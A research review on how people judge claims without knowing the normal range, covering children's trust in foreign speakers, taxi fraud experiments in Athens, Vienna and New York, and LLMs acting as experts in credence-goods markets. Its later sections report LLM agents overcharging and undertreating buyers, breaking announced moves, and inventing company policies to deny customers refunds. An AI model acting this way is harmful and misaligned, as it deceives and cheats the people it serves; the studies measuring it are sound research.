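A listener can therefore accept an odd answer either without noticing that it is odd or by noticing and making allowance for it. The guesthouse traveller never noticed that the linen fee was odd, whereas Clara noticed that her quote was high and allowed for it. The children with the dolls were more like Clara. They had just said that the largest was the heaviest, so they almost certainly noticed that the woman contradicted them. If openness is the right explanation, they noticed that the claim was odd but didn't count it against her. Such children already know that the claim is odd, so telling them wouldn't help. They would need to know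 whether small dolls are ever that heavy where the woman comes from.

### What children think could happen far away

The openness explanation assumes that children believe stranger things are possible in other countries. Bowman-Smith, Shtulman and Friedman tested this in *Distant Lands Make for Distant Possibilities*, without involving a speaker whom children could trust or distrust. They asked 120 children aged five to seven whether various things could happen. Some were improbable, such as keeping a zebra in a bedroom or drinking onion juice, and others were impossible, such as keeping a unicorn or eating lightning. Half the children answered about Canada, where they lived, and half about "a country very far away".

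On average, the children accepted 26% of the improbable events in Canada and 43% in the distant country. They also accepted more of the impossible events far away, about 9% against 1%, which suggests that some of them simply relaxed their standards. A second experiment, with 120 new children, added ordinary events such as owning a dog, and the increase was more selective. Acceptance of improbable events rose from 24% to 39% for the distant country, while the small rise for impossible events could have been chance. The children were also slightly less sure that ordinary events happened far away, as if they expected unusual things to be more likely there and ordinary things less likely.

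The claim about the dolls fits best among the improbable events, because no law of nature prevents a small doll from being heavy. A doll with lead inside would be heavy. A child who reasons this way could think the claim unlikely in Toronto but less so elsewhere.

But distance had a modest effect. Even the older children, aged six and a half to nearly eight, rejected improbable events set far away about half the time. Goulding, Shtulman and colleagues (2026) review this research in *Denying the possible* and conclude that children are far quicker than adults to deny that unusual things can happen, wherever the events are set. Many young children also treat their own conventions as universal, and some claim that coins have always been round and always will be. These findings make it a little harder to believe that the children in the doll experiment thought carefully about foreign dolls. They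 also make the children's first answers look more like politeness, because children mostly refuse to believe in onion juice, yet those in the experiment agreed 86% of the time that a tiny doll outweighed one ten times as heavy.

Other findings in the review better support the idea that children judge claims against a remembered range. Children were more willing to accept that someone could have a pet zebra after hearing about someone with a pet elephant. They were also more willing to believe that a chef could drink onion juice than that a sailor could. In both cases the experimenters supplied information that made the event seem closer to normal. Someone who wanted children to believe a strange claim could do the same by first describing a similar case or by saying that the thing happens in another country.

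Goulding and colleagues also discuss a recent proposal that people stop to reflect when they feel unsure of their first reaction, and that young children are poor at noticing when they are unsure. If so, a child may fail to check because they don't realize there is anything to be unsure about. Clara's calculation leaves out this possibility, since she knew that she didn't know how much prices varied. The reviewers note that a failure to notice uncertainty is hard to separate from a plain lack of knowledge, since a child who doesn't know how something could happen may feel certain that it can't.

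### When children side with the local speaker

A good deal of research seems to point the other way. In *Children's selective trust in native-accented speakers*, Kinzler, Corriveau and Harris showed four- and five-year-olds videos of two women, one speaking English with an American accent and the other with a Spanish one. The women then silently demonstrated different uses for the same unfamiliar object. About two thirds of the time, the children copied or chose the native-accented woman's use, and they did much the same in a second experiment where both women spoke only nonsense. Both women were bilingual and recorded both accents, so the researchers could swap the accents between them. This rules out the possibility that the children liked one of the women better, which the doll experiment could not rule out.

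Past accuracy can outweigh children's preference for native speakers. In *Accuracy Trumps Accent in Children's Endorsement of Object Labels*, Corriveau, Kinzler and Harris found that three-, four- and five-year-olds all initially preferred a native speaker to a foreign-accented one. The children then heard one woman name familiar objects correctly and the other misname them all, calling a brush a plate, for example. When the native speaker had been the inaccurate one, four-year-olds sided with the foreign-accented woman about 70% of the time and five-year-olds 75%, while three-year-olds were split evenly. In a second experiment, four-year-olds still preferred the foreign-accented woman, though less strongly (64%), when she had been right three times out of four and the native speaker only once.

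These results are weaker evidence against the openness explanation than they first appear, because the children in both studies had to choose between two speakers who disagreed. Someone who prefers a local guide when two guides disagree may still believe a foreign guide who is the only one there, and may even be slower to question her. The doll experiment found a difference in testing but none in first answers, a pattern that a forced choice between speakers could not have revealed.

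Corriveau and colleagues also asked children why the inaccurate woman had made a mistake. In the second experiment, when the foreign-accented woman made the mistakes, 65% of the four-year-olds said she "didn't know" the name, and the rest said she was "just pretending". When the native speaker made the mistakes and the foreign-accented woman was right, only 30% said the native speaker didn't know, and 70% said she was pretending. So children can excuse a local speaker's errors too, by saying she is pretending. But the experimenters offered only those two answers, so a child who thought that people where the woman came from really do call a brush a plate could not say so. The study therefore cannot show how often children think of legitimate variation.

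*Young Children's Trust in the False Testimony of ingroup versus outgroup speakers* (McDonald, 2013) reports an experiment with only one speaker. Each child looked through a window while a woman put a toy into one of three containers, and she then falsely claimed that it was in a different one. Three-year-olds believed her whether her accent was native or foreign. Four-year-olds believed her over what they had seen when her accent was native, but relied on what they had seen when it was foreign. *Selective credulity*, Ryerson University's summary of the work, suggests that children either expect more useful information from members of their own group or conform to them more.

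On this evidence, a foreign accent doesn't make children lenient about everything. The openness explanation could still hold, because the children had seen where the toy was, and its location doesn't depend on a country's customs. But the result makes discomfort less convincing as a general explanation, since four-year-olds who felt shy around a foreign-accented adult should have been slower to defy her. Dismissal explains this result best, although it was the weakest explanation for the results with the dolls. The children in McDonald's study were younger than the children with the dolls. Her foreign-accented speaker was also Asian while the native speaker was white, so the difference may have come from appearance as much as from accent.

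The two results could be compatible if children give a foreign speaker more leeway on unfamiliar objects and customs than on things the children have just seen for themselves. None of these experiments varied both the accent and the kind of claim, so this explanation is a guess.

### From children to adults and AI systems

Adults make similar allowances when they listen to foreign speakers. Rett and White describe a study in which Dutch listeners' brains showed the usual response to errors of grammatical gender when a native speaker made them, but not when a Turkish speaker did. In another study, Spanish listeners heard English-accented Spanish. Their response was weaker for gender errors, which learners often make, but not for number errors, which learners make less often. These adults seem to have had a fairly precise idea of which errors were normal, while the children who excused "that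 am" apparently did not.

Adults also thought sentences that left out information made more sense when they believed non-native speakers had written them, apparently because they attributed the omissions to difficulty with the language. A dishonest speaker could benefit from that leniency. But the readers were judging sentences, with no money or health at stake, and other research that Rett and White cite finds that adults tend to rate information from non-native speakers less favourably. An adult in the doll experiment might well be more suspicious of the foreign-accented woman.

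An AI system has no home country, but people have expectations about its mistakes. Rao, Wu and Cai (2024), in *Comprehending semantic and syntactic anomalies from an LLM versus human interlocutor*, recorded adults' brain activity as they read sentences with errors of meaning (such as setting the moon instead of the clock) or grammar. Some participants believed a large language model had written the sentences, and others believed people had. When readers attributed the sentences to the model, their brains responded less strongly to errors of meaning and more strongly to errors of grammar. One interpretation is that readers expected the model to get facts wrong but use correct grammar.

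That resembles the allowance children made for foreign speakers, though for a different kind of error. If people expect an AI system to say odd things, one more odd statement may not make them think less of it. But the participants read obvious nonsense, and a weaker brain response doesn't show that they would have believed it or left it unchecked. Someone who expects factual errors from a chatbot might check its answers more. Expectations may also have changed, because the participants who read sentences attributed to the model had first chatted with GPT-4, which newer models have long surpassed.

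Checking a chatbot's answer can also be harder. The children could lift two dolls to find out which was heavier, and they already had a firm belief about the answer. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar illness or tax rule may have neither advantage. How far the children's behaviour applies to AI also depends on why they held back. If they were shy about touching a stranger's dolls, it is weak evidence about chatbot users, because few people feel rude opening another tab to check a chatbot's answer. If they thought that things might be different where the woman came from, chatbot users could make the same mistake whenever they don't know what a normal answer looks like.

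## Taxi passengers in Athens who did not know the route or the tariff

Unlike the women with the dolls, who gained nothing when a child believed them, a taxi driver earns more by taking a visitor the long way round, and the visitor may never find out. Economists call a taxi ride in an unfamiliar city a credence good, which is a service whose quality or necessity the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. Car repairs, medical treatment and financial advice are other examples.

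In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2017) use a garage to explain the three ways to cheat such a buyer. A mechanic can replace more parts than the car needs (overprovision), do too little to get it running (underprovision), or charge for work he hasn't done (overcharging). In a taxi, overprovision is a detour, and overcharging is asking for more than the tariff allows for the distance driven. Underprovision would mean not reaching the destination, which even a passenger new to the city would notice.

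Fraud is easier to measure in taxis than in garages. When a mechanic replaces sound brake pads, an investigator often can't tell whether the reason was dishonesty, incompetence or just caution, but caution doesn't explain why a taxi driver would zigzag across a city.

### Three passengers, one journey

For *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (2013), Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues sent undercover passengers on 348 taxi rides in Athens. Three passengers at a time took separate taxis from the same stand to the same destination, leaving a minute or two apart so that they faced the same traffic. Each carried a GPS logger, and the researchers used the recorded routes to compare each journey with the shortest of the three and to calculate the correct fare for the distance driven.

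Each passenger in a trio played a different role. The "local" named the destination in Greek and said nothing else. The "non-local native" also spoke Greek, but asked whether the driver knew the place and said he wasn't familiar with the city. The "foreigner" said the same in English.

These roles separate ignorance of the route from ignorance of the tariff, because taxi tariffs are the same all over Greece. A Greek from another city may not know the streets of Athens but probably knows how taxis charge, while a foreigner probably knows neither. Any difference in how drivers treated the local and the non-local Greek should therefore come from ignorance of the route, and any difference between the non-local Greek and the foreigner should come from ignorance of the tariff.

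| Role | Seems to know the route | Seems to know the tariff | Average extra distance (first 174 rides) | Overcharged (all 348 rides) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | yes | yes | 3% | 6% for the two Greek roles together |
| Greek from elsewhere | no | yes | 8% | |
| Foreigner | no | no | 8% | 23% |

The distances come from the working-paper version of *What Drives Taxi Drivers?*, in which Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2011) analysed the first half of the rides. Drivers took longer detours with foreigners and with Greeks from elsewhere than with locals, but no longer with foreigners than with Greeks from elsewhere. Foreigners were more likely than either group of Greeks to get a manipulated bill. The published article estimates that not knowing the tariff made this about fifteen percentage points more likely. When overcharging happened, it added about 3 euros, or a quarter of the fare,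 while the average detour cost less than 1 euro.

Most drivers were honest. They charged 77% of the foreigners correctly, although they would probably never see these passengers again and would have kept all the money from any overcharge.

The researchers also varied how rich the passengers looked. Some wore suits and carried briefcases, while others wore casual clothes and carried backpacks. The working paper reported somewhat more fraud against the richer-looking passengers. The published article, with twice as many rides, found that perceived income seemed to have no effect, so drivers apparently chose whom to cheat based on how much passengers seemed to know.

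### Other reasons to cheat a foreigner

Drivers treated Greeks from outside Athens like foreigners when choosing the route and much like locals when writing the bill. Balafoutas and colleagues argue that this counts against two other explanations for why drivers might treat locals better, which are that a local could become a regular customer or knows where to complain. If either explanation were right, drivers should have treated Greeks from outside Athens worse than locals but better than foreigners in both respects.

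This reply is more convincing about detours than about bills. The researchers themselves point out that a driver accused of a detour can say he was avoiding traffic, but he has no such excuse for a false bill. Complaints are therefore a bigger threat to a driver who overcharges, and a foreigner who can't complain in Greek may be a safe person to overcharge even if he knows the tariff. Kerschbamer and Sutter also say their data can't rule out that some drivers are simply more willing to cheat foreigners.

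The experiment shows clearly that drivers exploit ignorance of the route, and somewhat less clearly that they exploit ignorance of the tariff. A fourth role, such as an English speaker who mentioned the correct tariff when he got in, would have helped test the second claim. If drivers had overcharged him as often as other foreigners, ignorance of the tariff could not have been the reason for the overcharging.

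### False charges that resemble real ones

In July 2010, a Greek taxi cost 0.66 euros per kilometre by day and 1.16 euros between midnight and 5 a.m., plus a fixed fee and surcharges for certain services. Correct fares for the same distance could therefore differ considerably, and a driver could hide a false charge in this legitimate variation.

Most of the drivers who overcharged seem to have done so by adding bogus surcharges or using the wrong tariff. Of the 19 overcharges in the first 174 rides, 12 were bogus surcharges and 6 were the night tariff applied during the day. In the remaining case, the driver left the meter off and named a price. In a second Athens experiment, 53 of 74 overcharges were excessive extras for trips to or from the airport, the port, the railway station or the bus station.

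A passenger who knows the tariff can reject such an extra immediately, but one who doesn't is in the same position as the traveller with the linen fee. The drivers' preference for surcharges fits the idea that a false claim is harder to detect when people don't know the normal range. But drivers may also prefer surcharges simply because they are convenient. In Vienna, a driver can add one by pressing a small button on the meter.

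Foreign taxi passengers seem to do worse in Vienna than in Athens. In *The effect of priming on fraud*, Bindra and Pearce (2022) had 40 testers take 600 taxi rides in Vienna. The testers all spoke English and said they did not know the way. Their fares averaged about 44% more than the correct fare for the best route. The routes were about as short as they could be, so the excess came from overcharging. Since no tester posed as a local, the study cannot show how much of the 44% was due to the passengers' apparent ignorance.

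Dishonest drivers in New York have even more real charges to imitate. According to the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Taxi Fare*, a passenger may owe a state congestion surcharge, a separate congestion toll and any other tolls on top of the metered fare. The New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI Investigation Results in Six Guilty Pleas* (2021) reports that six current and former drivers admitted overcharging passengers by inflating tolls or inventing them.

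### When the employer pays

Someone who could check a bill may not bother if someone else is paying. Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2013), in *Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market*, tested whether drivers take advantage of this. Their passengers all spoke Greek, said they weren't from Athens and asked for a receipt. Half added that they needed it so their employer would reimburse them.

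The published study covered 400 rides. LSE Business Review's *Taking uninformed consumers for a ride* (2017) reports that drivers charged dishonestly on 37% of rides when the passenger said an employer was paying, and on 20% when the passenger didn't mention who was paying. The average price was 6.7% higher when an employer was paying, but the detours were not longer.

Both groups seemed equally ignorant, so ignorance cannot explain the gap. The researchers argue that drivers expected reimbursed passengers to have little reason to check or dispute the bill. Clara would be in a similar position if her employer owned the car. If she had to pay the second mechanic's 15 euros herself while her employer kept the savings, the check would not be worth buying for her, however suspicious she was. A detour, however, wastes the passenger's own time, which may be why drivers did not change the routes.

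Drivers may also feel less guilty about cheating a company than a person. The researchers answer that less guilt would have led to longer detours too, but a driver who felt no guilt might still prefer overcharging because it takes no extra time or petrol. In an earlier analysis of 256 rides, the effect of reimbursement differed between men and women. Drivers overcharged men on 14% of ordinary rides and 37.5% of reimbursed ones, but they overcharged women on about 30% of ordinary rides and reimbursement barely changed that rate. Perhaps drivers expected women to avoid an argument whoever was paying, but the experiment didn't test this.

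### What the passengers would have done

Neither Athens experiment measured anyone's vigilance. The passengers followed a script, and in the second experiment they always paid exactly what the driver asked. A real tourist might question the surcharge, follow the route on her phone or refuse to pay.

The experiments measured how drivers treat passengers who seem unlikely to catch them cheating. Drivers carry strangers every day and lose money or face an argument if they misjudge one, so their choices are some evidence that uninformed passengers check less. This evidence is indirect, because drivers could be wrong about tourists, or could think that tourists are suspicious but can't prove anything.

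Balafoutas and colleagues cite a Swiss study that suggests a similar pattern in surgery. The average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. The difference may arise because surgeons recommend fewer unnecessary operations to patients who could question them, or because doctors and their relatives are warier of surgery.

Withdrawal is easier to study in a laboratory. Kerschbamer and Sutter describe an experiment with 936 participants in which buyers could refuse to deal with a seller. When no rule prevented sellers from cheating, buyers traded only 45% of the time. When sellers had to provide a service good enough for the buyer's needs, trade rose to 82%. This supports Mercier's view that people who cannot judge a source often keep away from it. But these buyers knew from the rules how a seller could profit at their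 expense. A tourist looking at an unfamiliar surcharge may not realize there is anything to avoid, and she has usually taken the ride by the time she sees it.

### Hiding one's ignorance

In *Don't get taken for a ride*, Balafoutas advises passengers not to let the driver know that they are lost. His experiment supports this, since the "local" avoided most detours just by naming the destination and keeping quiet.

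But staying silent protects passengers only from drivers who choose whom to cheat. In New York, Tang (2020), in *Individual Heterogeneity and Cultural Attitudes in Credence Goods Provision*, found that some drivers almost always take detours and others almost never do. The Athens researchers probably never met the same driver twice, so they cannot tell how many of the drivers who cheated them would also have cheated a local.

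Pretending to have a benchmark did not help in Vienna. Some testers told the driver that they had looked up Uber's price and it "seemed cheap", but they paid no less than the others. The bluff was weak because they gave no figure and had just admitted that they did not know the way. Other testers mentioned a study in which about 80% of taxi drivers had been honest, and their fares were about 5% higher. Bindra and Pearce suggest that this remark may have changed how likely drivers thought they were to get caught. A driver might reasonably conclude that a passenger who praises taxi drivers' honesty won't check the bill.

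### Fixed fares, meters and maps

A fixed fare removes the reason for a detour, because the driver earns nothing from the extra distance. *Do Digital Platforms Reduce Moral Hazard?* (Liu, Brynjolfsson and Dowlatabadi, 2019) compared 90,431 New York taxi trips with Uber trips between the same two places at almost the same time. On metered trips to and from airports, the taxis drove 8% further than the Uber cars, and further still when the passenger seemed to be from out of town. The difference disappeared between Manhattan and JFK Airport, where taxis charged a flat 52 dollars. One of the researchers worked for Uber, which also supplied data, but a study that did not involve Uber found a similar pattern. *Pricing Schemes and Seller Fraud* (Liu, Vergara‐Cobos and Zhou, 2019) compared local and non-local taxi passengers, and the gap between them widened when drivers had more to gain from driving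 further, but only on metered trips.

A fixed fare can also reduce the normal range to a single number. Athens International Airport's *Taxi and Limousine* lists a flat fare to the city centre of 40 euros by day and 55 by night, with all surcharges included. A passenger can recognise any extra charge on that route as false without knowing anything else about Greek taxis, but she does have to know the fare. ENIKOS's *Οδηγός ταξί χρέωσε 175 ευρώ για διαδρομή από το «Ελ. Βενιζέλος»* (2026) reports the arrest in July of a 21-year-old driver who charged 175 euros for the trip. Καραγεώργου's *Αυξήσεις στις τιμές των ταξί* (2026) reports that airport fares were about to rise in September, so returning visitors may also remember an outdated figure.

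Meters don't fully protect passengers, who still have to know whether the driver has chosen the right rate. New York's meters have a setting that doubles the fare outside the city limits. *Taxi and Limousine Commission Releases Rate Code 4 Overcharge Review Findings* (2010) reports that the city's taxi regulator reviewed 361 million trips and found 286,000 on which drivers had used this setting inside the city. The average overcharge was about 4 dollars. More than half of the drivers involved had done it only once or twice, but 88 had done it at least 500 times.

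The commission then had every taxi fitted with an alert that appears on the passenger's screen when the out-of-town rate is on. The commission now also tells passengers that on an ordinary city trip the screen should read "Rate #01 – Standard City Rate". The alert gives passengers a benchmark when they need it, even if they have never seen a New York tariff. The commission also promised to keep scanning trip records, which can catch a driver even when no passenger suspects anything.

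Uber passengers can check the route themselves, because the app shows the car's position and the suggested route, and they can also complain in the app. Uber adjusted the fare on one New York trip in 170, most often because of an "inefficient route", while taxi passengers complained about only one trip in 6,356. The figures aren't directly comparable, since a complaint doesn't always lead to a refund, but they suggest that people check and object more when it's easy to do so. Drivers may still risk a detour if it pays enough. The abstract of the published version of *Do Digital Platforms Reduce Moral Hazard?* adds that Uber drivers also took longer routes on airport trips when high demand had raised their fares.

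## AI experts selling services that buyers cannot judge

The passengers in Athens followed a script, so those experiments could not show what uninformed customers choose to do. In 2025, Alexander Erlei, a researcher at the University of Göttingen, studied such choices in online markets where buyers could either hire an expert who might cheat them or stay out of the market. In some of these markets, the experts were LLMs.

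### One round of the game

Four experts compete for four buyers. Each buyer has a problem that is equally likely to be big or small, and only the experts can tell which. An expert can provide an expensive treatment, which costs 6 points to provide and solves either problem, or a cheap one, which costs 2 and solves only a small problem. A solved problem is worth 10 points to the buyer and an unsolved one nothing, but she pays either way. Each expert posts a price for each treatment. The buyer sees all the prices, then either picks an expert or stays out and earns 1.6 points. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) used the same basic game in an experiment with 936 participants.

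Suppose an expert posts prices of 3 and 7 points, and a buyer with a big problem picks him. If he is honest, he provides the expensive treatment for 7 and makes 1 point, and the buyer gains 3. If he provides the cheap treatment but still charges 7, he makes 5 points, while the buyer loses 7 and still has her problem. This is underprovision, which Erlei calls undertreatment, combined with overcharging. If her problem had been small, the cheap treatment would have solved it, and she couldn't have told that she had overpaid by 4 points. At these prices, a buyer gains 5 points on average from an expert who is always honest and loses 2 to one who always cheats.

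With no rule in place, experts can do all of this. Erlei compared that with two rules, verifiability and liability. Under verifiability, buyers can see which treatment they received, so an expert must charge the posted price for it. He can still undertreat, but whether he profits from it depends on his prices. If he charges 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one, he makes 1 point on either and has no reason to cheat. If he charges 4 and 7, he makes 2 points on the cheap treatment and 1 on the expensive one, so he gains by undertreating. Buyers know the experts' costs, so they can use these margins as a benchmark. Under liability, the expert has to solve the problem, but he can still charge the higher price for a small one.

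### Who cheated and who stayed out

About 300 Americans played as experts and another 300 as buyers. The players were anonymous and would not deal with each other again, so an expert risked nothing by cheating. Even so, only 15 to 20% of the experts overcharged, and about 30% planned to cheat at least one buyer.

Erlei told the LLM, an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to maximize the earnings of the human expert it represented, and it cheated nearly as much as the rules allowed. With no rule, it gave every buyer the cheap treatment at the higher price. Under verifiability, it still gave everyone the cheap treatment. Under liability, it chose the right treatment but always charged the higher price. It also often cheated in simulations where Erlei gave it no goal, so the instruction to maximize earnings doesn't fully explain the cheating.

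One version of the LLM had only the game's instructions. Another also had records of 300 buyers' choices in human markets, showing the prices each buyer saw and the expert she picked. (Erlei calls this training, but he put the records in the prompt and didn't change the model.)

| Rule | Experts | Buyers who hired an expert | Average total for a group's buyers | Average total for its experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
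| None | Humans | 66% | 7.4 | 3.2 |
| | LLM with instructions only | 44% | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| | LLM with human records | 47% | −0.3 | 9.3 |
| Verifiability | Humans | 67% | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| | LLM with instructions only | about 51% | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| | LLM with human records | 66% | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Liability | Humans | 78% | 10.1 | 5.2 |
| | LLM with instructions only | 78% | 7.6 | 12.4 |
| | LLM with human records | 77% | 7.6 | 12.3 |

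Four buyers who all stay out earn 6.4 points in total. The human groups varied in size, so their totals are only roughly comparable with the others. The 51% can be calculated from the incomes in its row.

With no rule, buyers were much less willing to hire an LLM than a human. High prices don't explain this. The LLM with human records posted prices of 3 and 7, the second most common pair among the human experts, but attracted 47% of buyers, compared with 66% for human experts. The LLM with only instructions posted lower prices, 3 and 5, and attracted 44%. Buyers apparently distrusted the LLM itself, although Erlei recruited the buyers for the human and LLM markets separately, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

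The buyers' withdrawal counts against the idea that people without a benchmark accept what they get. It was the right decision, since an average visit to these LLMs earned a buyer nothing or lost her 2 points. Mercier's view predicts it better than Levine's does.

But like the buyers in the 2011 experiment, Erlei's buyers knew from the rules how an expert could profit at their expense. They also had to answer questions about the game correctly before they could play, and in the human markets around 60% of the people who started the surveys didn't get through. Erlei's experiment therefore shows what people do once they suspect a seller and can't check, but it doesn't test whether ignorance of the normal range keeps them from becoming suspicious.

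Almost half the buyers still hired an LLM that cheated every customer. Some of them may have been gambling rather than trusting it, since buyers in the human market who were more willing to take risks were more likely to hire an expert.

They also knew they were dealing with an LLM. *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) reports on research in which people cooperated less when an AI system made decisions for their partner, but behaved normally when they were unsure whether one was involved. If that applies to markets too, distrust of AI protects only buyers who know that an AI is involved. Not everyone distrusts AI, though. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026) surveys economic experiments in which some people underused helpful AI systems and others relied too much on poor ones.

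Liability removed the difference in buyers' willingness to hire. It guaranteed that the treatment would work but didn't stop the LLMs from overcharging, so they kept much more of the gains than human experts did. A third version of the LLM, which had records of simulated markets, charged only 6 points under liability, and its buyers did better than those of the human experts.

### Prices that looked honest

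Under verifiability, the LLM with human records attracted as many buyers as human experts did, then undertreated all of its buyers who had a big problem. It charged 4 and 8, for a profit of 2 points on either treatment. The LLM with only instructions charged 4 and 7, so buyers who looked only at prices should have preferred it. But it attracted about 51% of buyers, while the more expensive LLM attracted 66%.

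Erlei's explanation is that buyers looked at the margins. When margins are equal, an expert gains nothing by choosing the wrong treatment. Human experts in that position are mostly honest, but the LLM was not. About a third of all its potential buyers had a big problem, hired it, paid 4 points and got nothing in return. Buyers who hired it earned 1 point on average, less than the 1.6 they would have earned by staying out.

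The margins are a more likely reason for buyers' preference for this LLM than the knowledge that it had learned from human markets. That knowledge may have reassured buyers, but buyers in the markets with no rule had it too, and they were no keener to hire this LLM than the other versions.

These buyers had a benchmark that was sensible for human sellers. It failed because the LLM posted the prices an honest person would post but still undertreated its customers. Undertreating them earned it nothing extra, but the prices attracted more customers. When there was no rule, many buyers stayed away, as people can when they know they have no idea what is normal. Someone who applies a human normal range to an AI system may see no reason to stay away.

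### Showing buyers the goal

Erlei next let human experts hand their decisions to the same LLM, and a large majority did. In some markets, the LLM always maximized the expert's own earnings. In others, the expert could choose its goal, for example to maximize the combined earnings of expert and buyer or to make their earnings equal. All 610 buyers knew which experts had delegated, but only half could see each LLM's goal. The experts didn't know that anyone might see it.

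With no rule against cheating, the results were as follows.

| The LLM's goal | Could buyers see it? | Buyers who hired an expert | Average earnings per buyer | Average earnings per expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the expert's own earnings | no | 70% | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Always the expert's own earnings | yes | 56% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Chosen by the expert | no | 66% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Chosen by the expert | yes | 80% | 2.9 | 1.5 |

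When buyers learned that the LLMs were selfish, more of them stayed out of the market, and those who remained more often chose experts who had not delegated to an LLM. When experts could choose the LLM's goal and buyers could see it, buyers moved to LLMs that took their interests into account. The share choosing a selfish LLM fell from 53% to 11%, while the share choosing one that maximized combined earnings rose from 20% to 58%. The selfish LLM had been popular while its goal was hidden because it charged less, 3 and 5 points compared with 4 and 8 for the others.

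Buyers in this game can learn a lot from an LLM's goal. Solving a big problem costs the expert 6 points and earns the buyer 10, so an LLM that maximizes combined earnings has no reason to undertreat. In the model by Oktar and colleagues, this LLM would have a benevolence of one half and the selfish one a benevolence of zero. Buyers normally have to guess a speaker's benevolence from what the speaker stands to gain, but here disclosure revealed it.

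Disclosure doesn't rule out all cheating. Overcharging moves money from the buyer to the expert and leaves their combined earnings unchanged. In simulations under liability, the LLM that maximized combined earnings overcharged 92% of the time, while the one that aimed for equal earnings charged the honest price 98% of the time.

The disclosed goals were also true, because Erlei's software put them in the prompts. Experts earned most when their LLM had a selfish goal that buyers couldn't see, so in a real market a dishonest expert would have reason to hide the goal or lie about it. Erlei argues that without regulation, buyers would probably treat such disclosures as claims an expert could make whether or not they were true.

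An AI system's account of what it will do may also be unreliable. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), nine models played games in which each had publicly announced a move, and they then made a different move in 56.6% of cases. The researchers had written the announcements, and some of the changes harmed nobody, so this is not a rate of lying in the ordinary sense. But it suggests that an outsider would have to inspect an AI system's instructions, and probably its conduct, before buyers could rely on a disclosed goal.

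### LLMs on both sides, and what reputation changed

In Erlei's earliest simulations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet also played the buyers, who never hired an expert unless liability applied. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, repeated the exercise with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in both roles. They simulated 600 one-round markets and additional 16-round markets.

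In the one-round markets with no rule, the LLM buyers hired only the experts who were trying to maximize combined earnings, and these experts set prices so low that they lost money. Under liability, every buyer again entered the market. Under verifiability, all the buyers hired experts with no stated goal, who charged 4 and 7 for the two treatments and usually undertreated them. None hired the selfish experts, who charged 5 and 9 and so earned the same margin on either treatment. The LLM buyers seem to have chosen experts by how low their prices were, whereas Erlei's human buyers seem to have looked at the margins.

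Over 16 rounds, competition pushed prices down and most buyers took part, but the cheating continued. In half of these markets, buyers could recognize an expert they had used before. Erlei and Meub call this reputation, although buyers learned nothing about how an expert had treated other buyers. The figures for humans below come from the 2011 experiment with 936 participants.

| Experts, with no rule | Big problems undertreated, without and with reputation | Earnings per buyer per round, without and with reputation |
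|---|---|---|
| Humans (with human buyers) | 73%, 64% | 1.2, 0.9 |
| GPT-5.1 with no stated goal | 100%, 87% | 1.6, 2.9 |
| GPT-5.1 maximizing its own earnings | 100%, 100% | 2.5, 0.9 |
| GPT-5.1 aiming for equal earnings | 2%, 5% | 5.6, 4.4 |
| GPT-5.1 maximizing combined earnings | 6%, 3% | 6.2, 6.4 |

Erlei and Meub conclude that reputation has ambiguous effects, since it seemed to help buyers whose experts had no stated goal and hurt buyers whose experts were selfish. But their averages suggest that buyers' earnings differed largely because the mix of big and small problems differed. A buyer's average gain from a visit is 10 times the share of problems solved, minus the price she paid. By that formula, the selfish experts solved about 69% of problems without reputation and 48% with it. They undertreated every big problem in both cases, so they solved only small ones. Buyers in the market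 without reputation must therefore have had more small problems, which nobody in the market could influence. By the same calculation, the problem mix also accounts for most of the apparent benefit to buyers whose experts had no stated goal.

The undertreatment rates are better evidence, and they show that reputation made experts with no stated goal somewhat more honest but had no effect on the selfish ones. An undertreated buyer knows that her problem is still there, so she can judge the expert better than Clara could judge her garage. The LLM buyers made little use of this information and kept hiring experts who had cheated them.

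The human row is also a reason to be careful when comparing LLMs with people. In 2011, human experts undertreated most of the big problems they saw, while in Erlei's one-round markets only about 30% of human experts planned to cheat anyone at all. GPT-5.1 with no stated goal cheated more than either group, but how much more dishonest it looks depends heavily on which group it is compared with.

Another possible remedy combines reputation with something close to liability. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, simulated an online shop with GPT-4o agents as buyers and sellers. When ratings were the only safeguard, the sellers misrepresented the quality of their goods. In other markets, a seller could back a claim with a deposit, and a buyer could pay a small fee to challenge the claim and receive the deposit if it was false. This reduced deception,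 as it had in an earlier experiment with LLM sellers and human buyers.

However, these buyers found out the quality after they had paid. A patient may never learn that an operation was unnecessary, and so may never challenge it. Liability in Erlei's game doesn't have this weakness, because the game itself makes undertreatment impossible. But real courts need evidence, and Erlei and Meub note that it is often impossible to prove that an expert was fraudulent or negligent.

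### Would newer models cheat?

Newer models have since replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.1. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models as customer-service agents. Each model first had to show that it knew what a customer was entitled to, such as a refund. It then spoke to a simulated customer under private instructions that favoured the company but didn't mention lying. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 almost never lied, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied to more than half the customers. When instructed to deny the claim and give a false explanation, 13 of the 18 models lied more than 80% of the time, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still almost never did.

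The usual lie was an invented company policy, such as a rule against refunds for opened packages. Like the linen fee, it is plausible because shops do have such rules and a customer may not know which ones are normal. Among the 11 models that lied most readily, customers who started out distrustful caught 72% of the lies, while trusting ones caught 32%. The researchers designed the trusting customers to check less, so the gap indicates how much checking can help when the real policy is available to look up, not how often people check.

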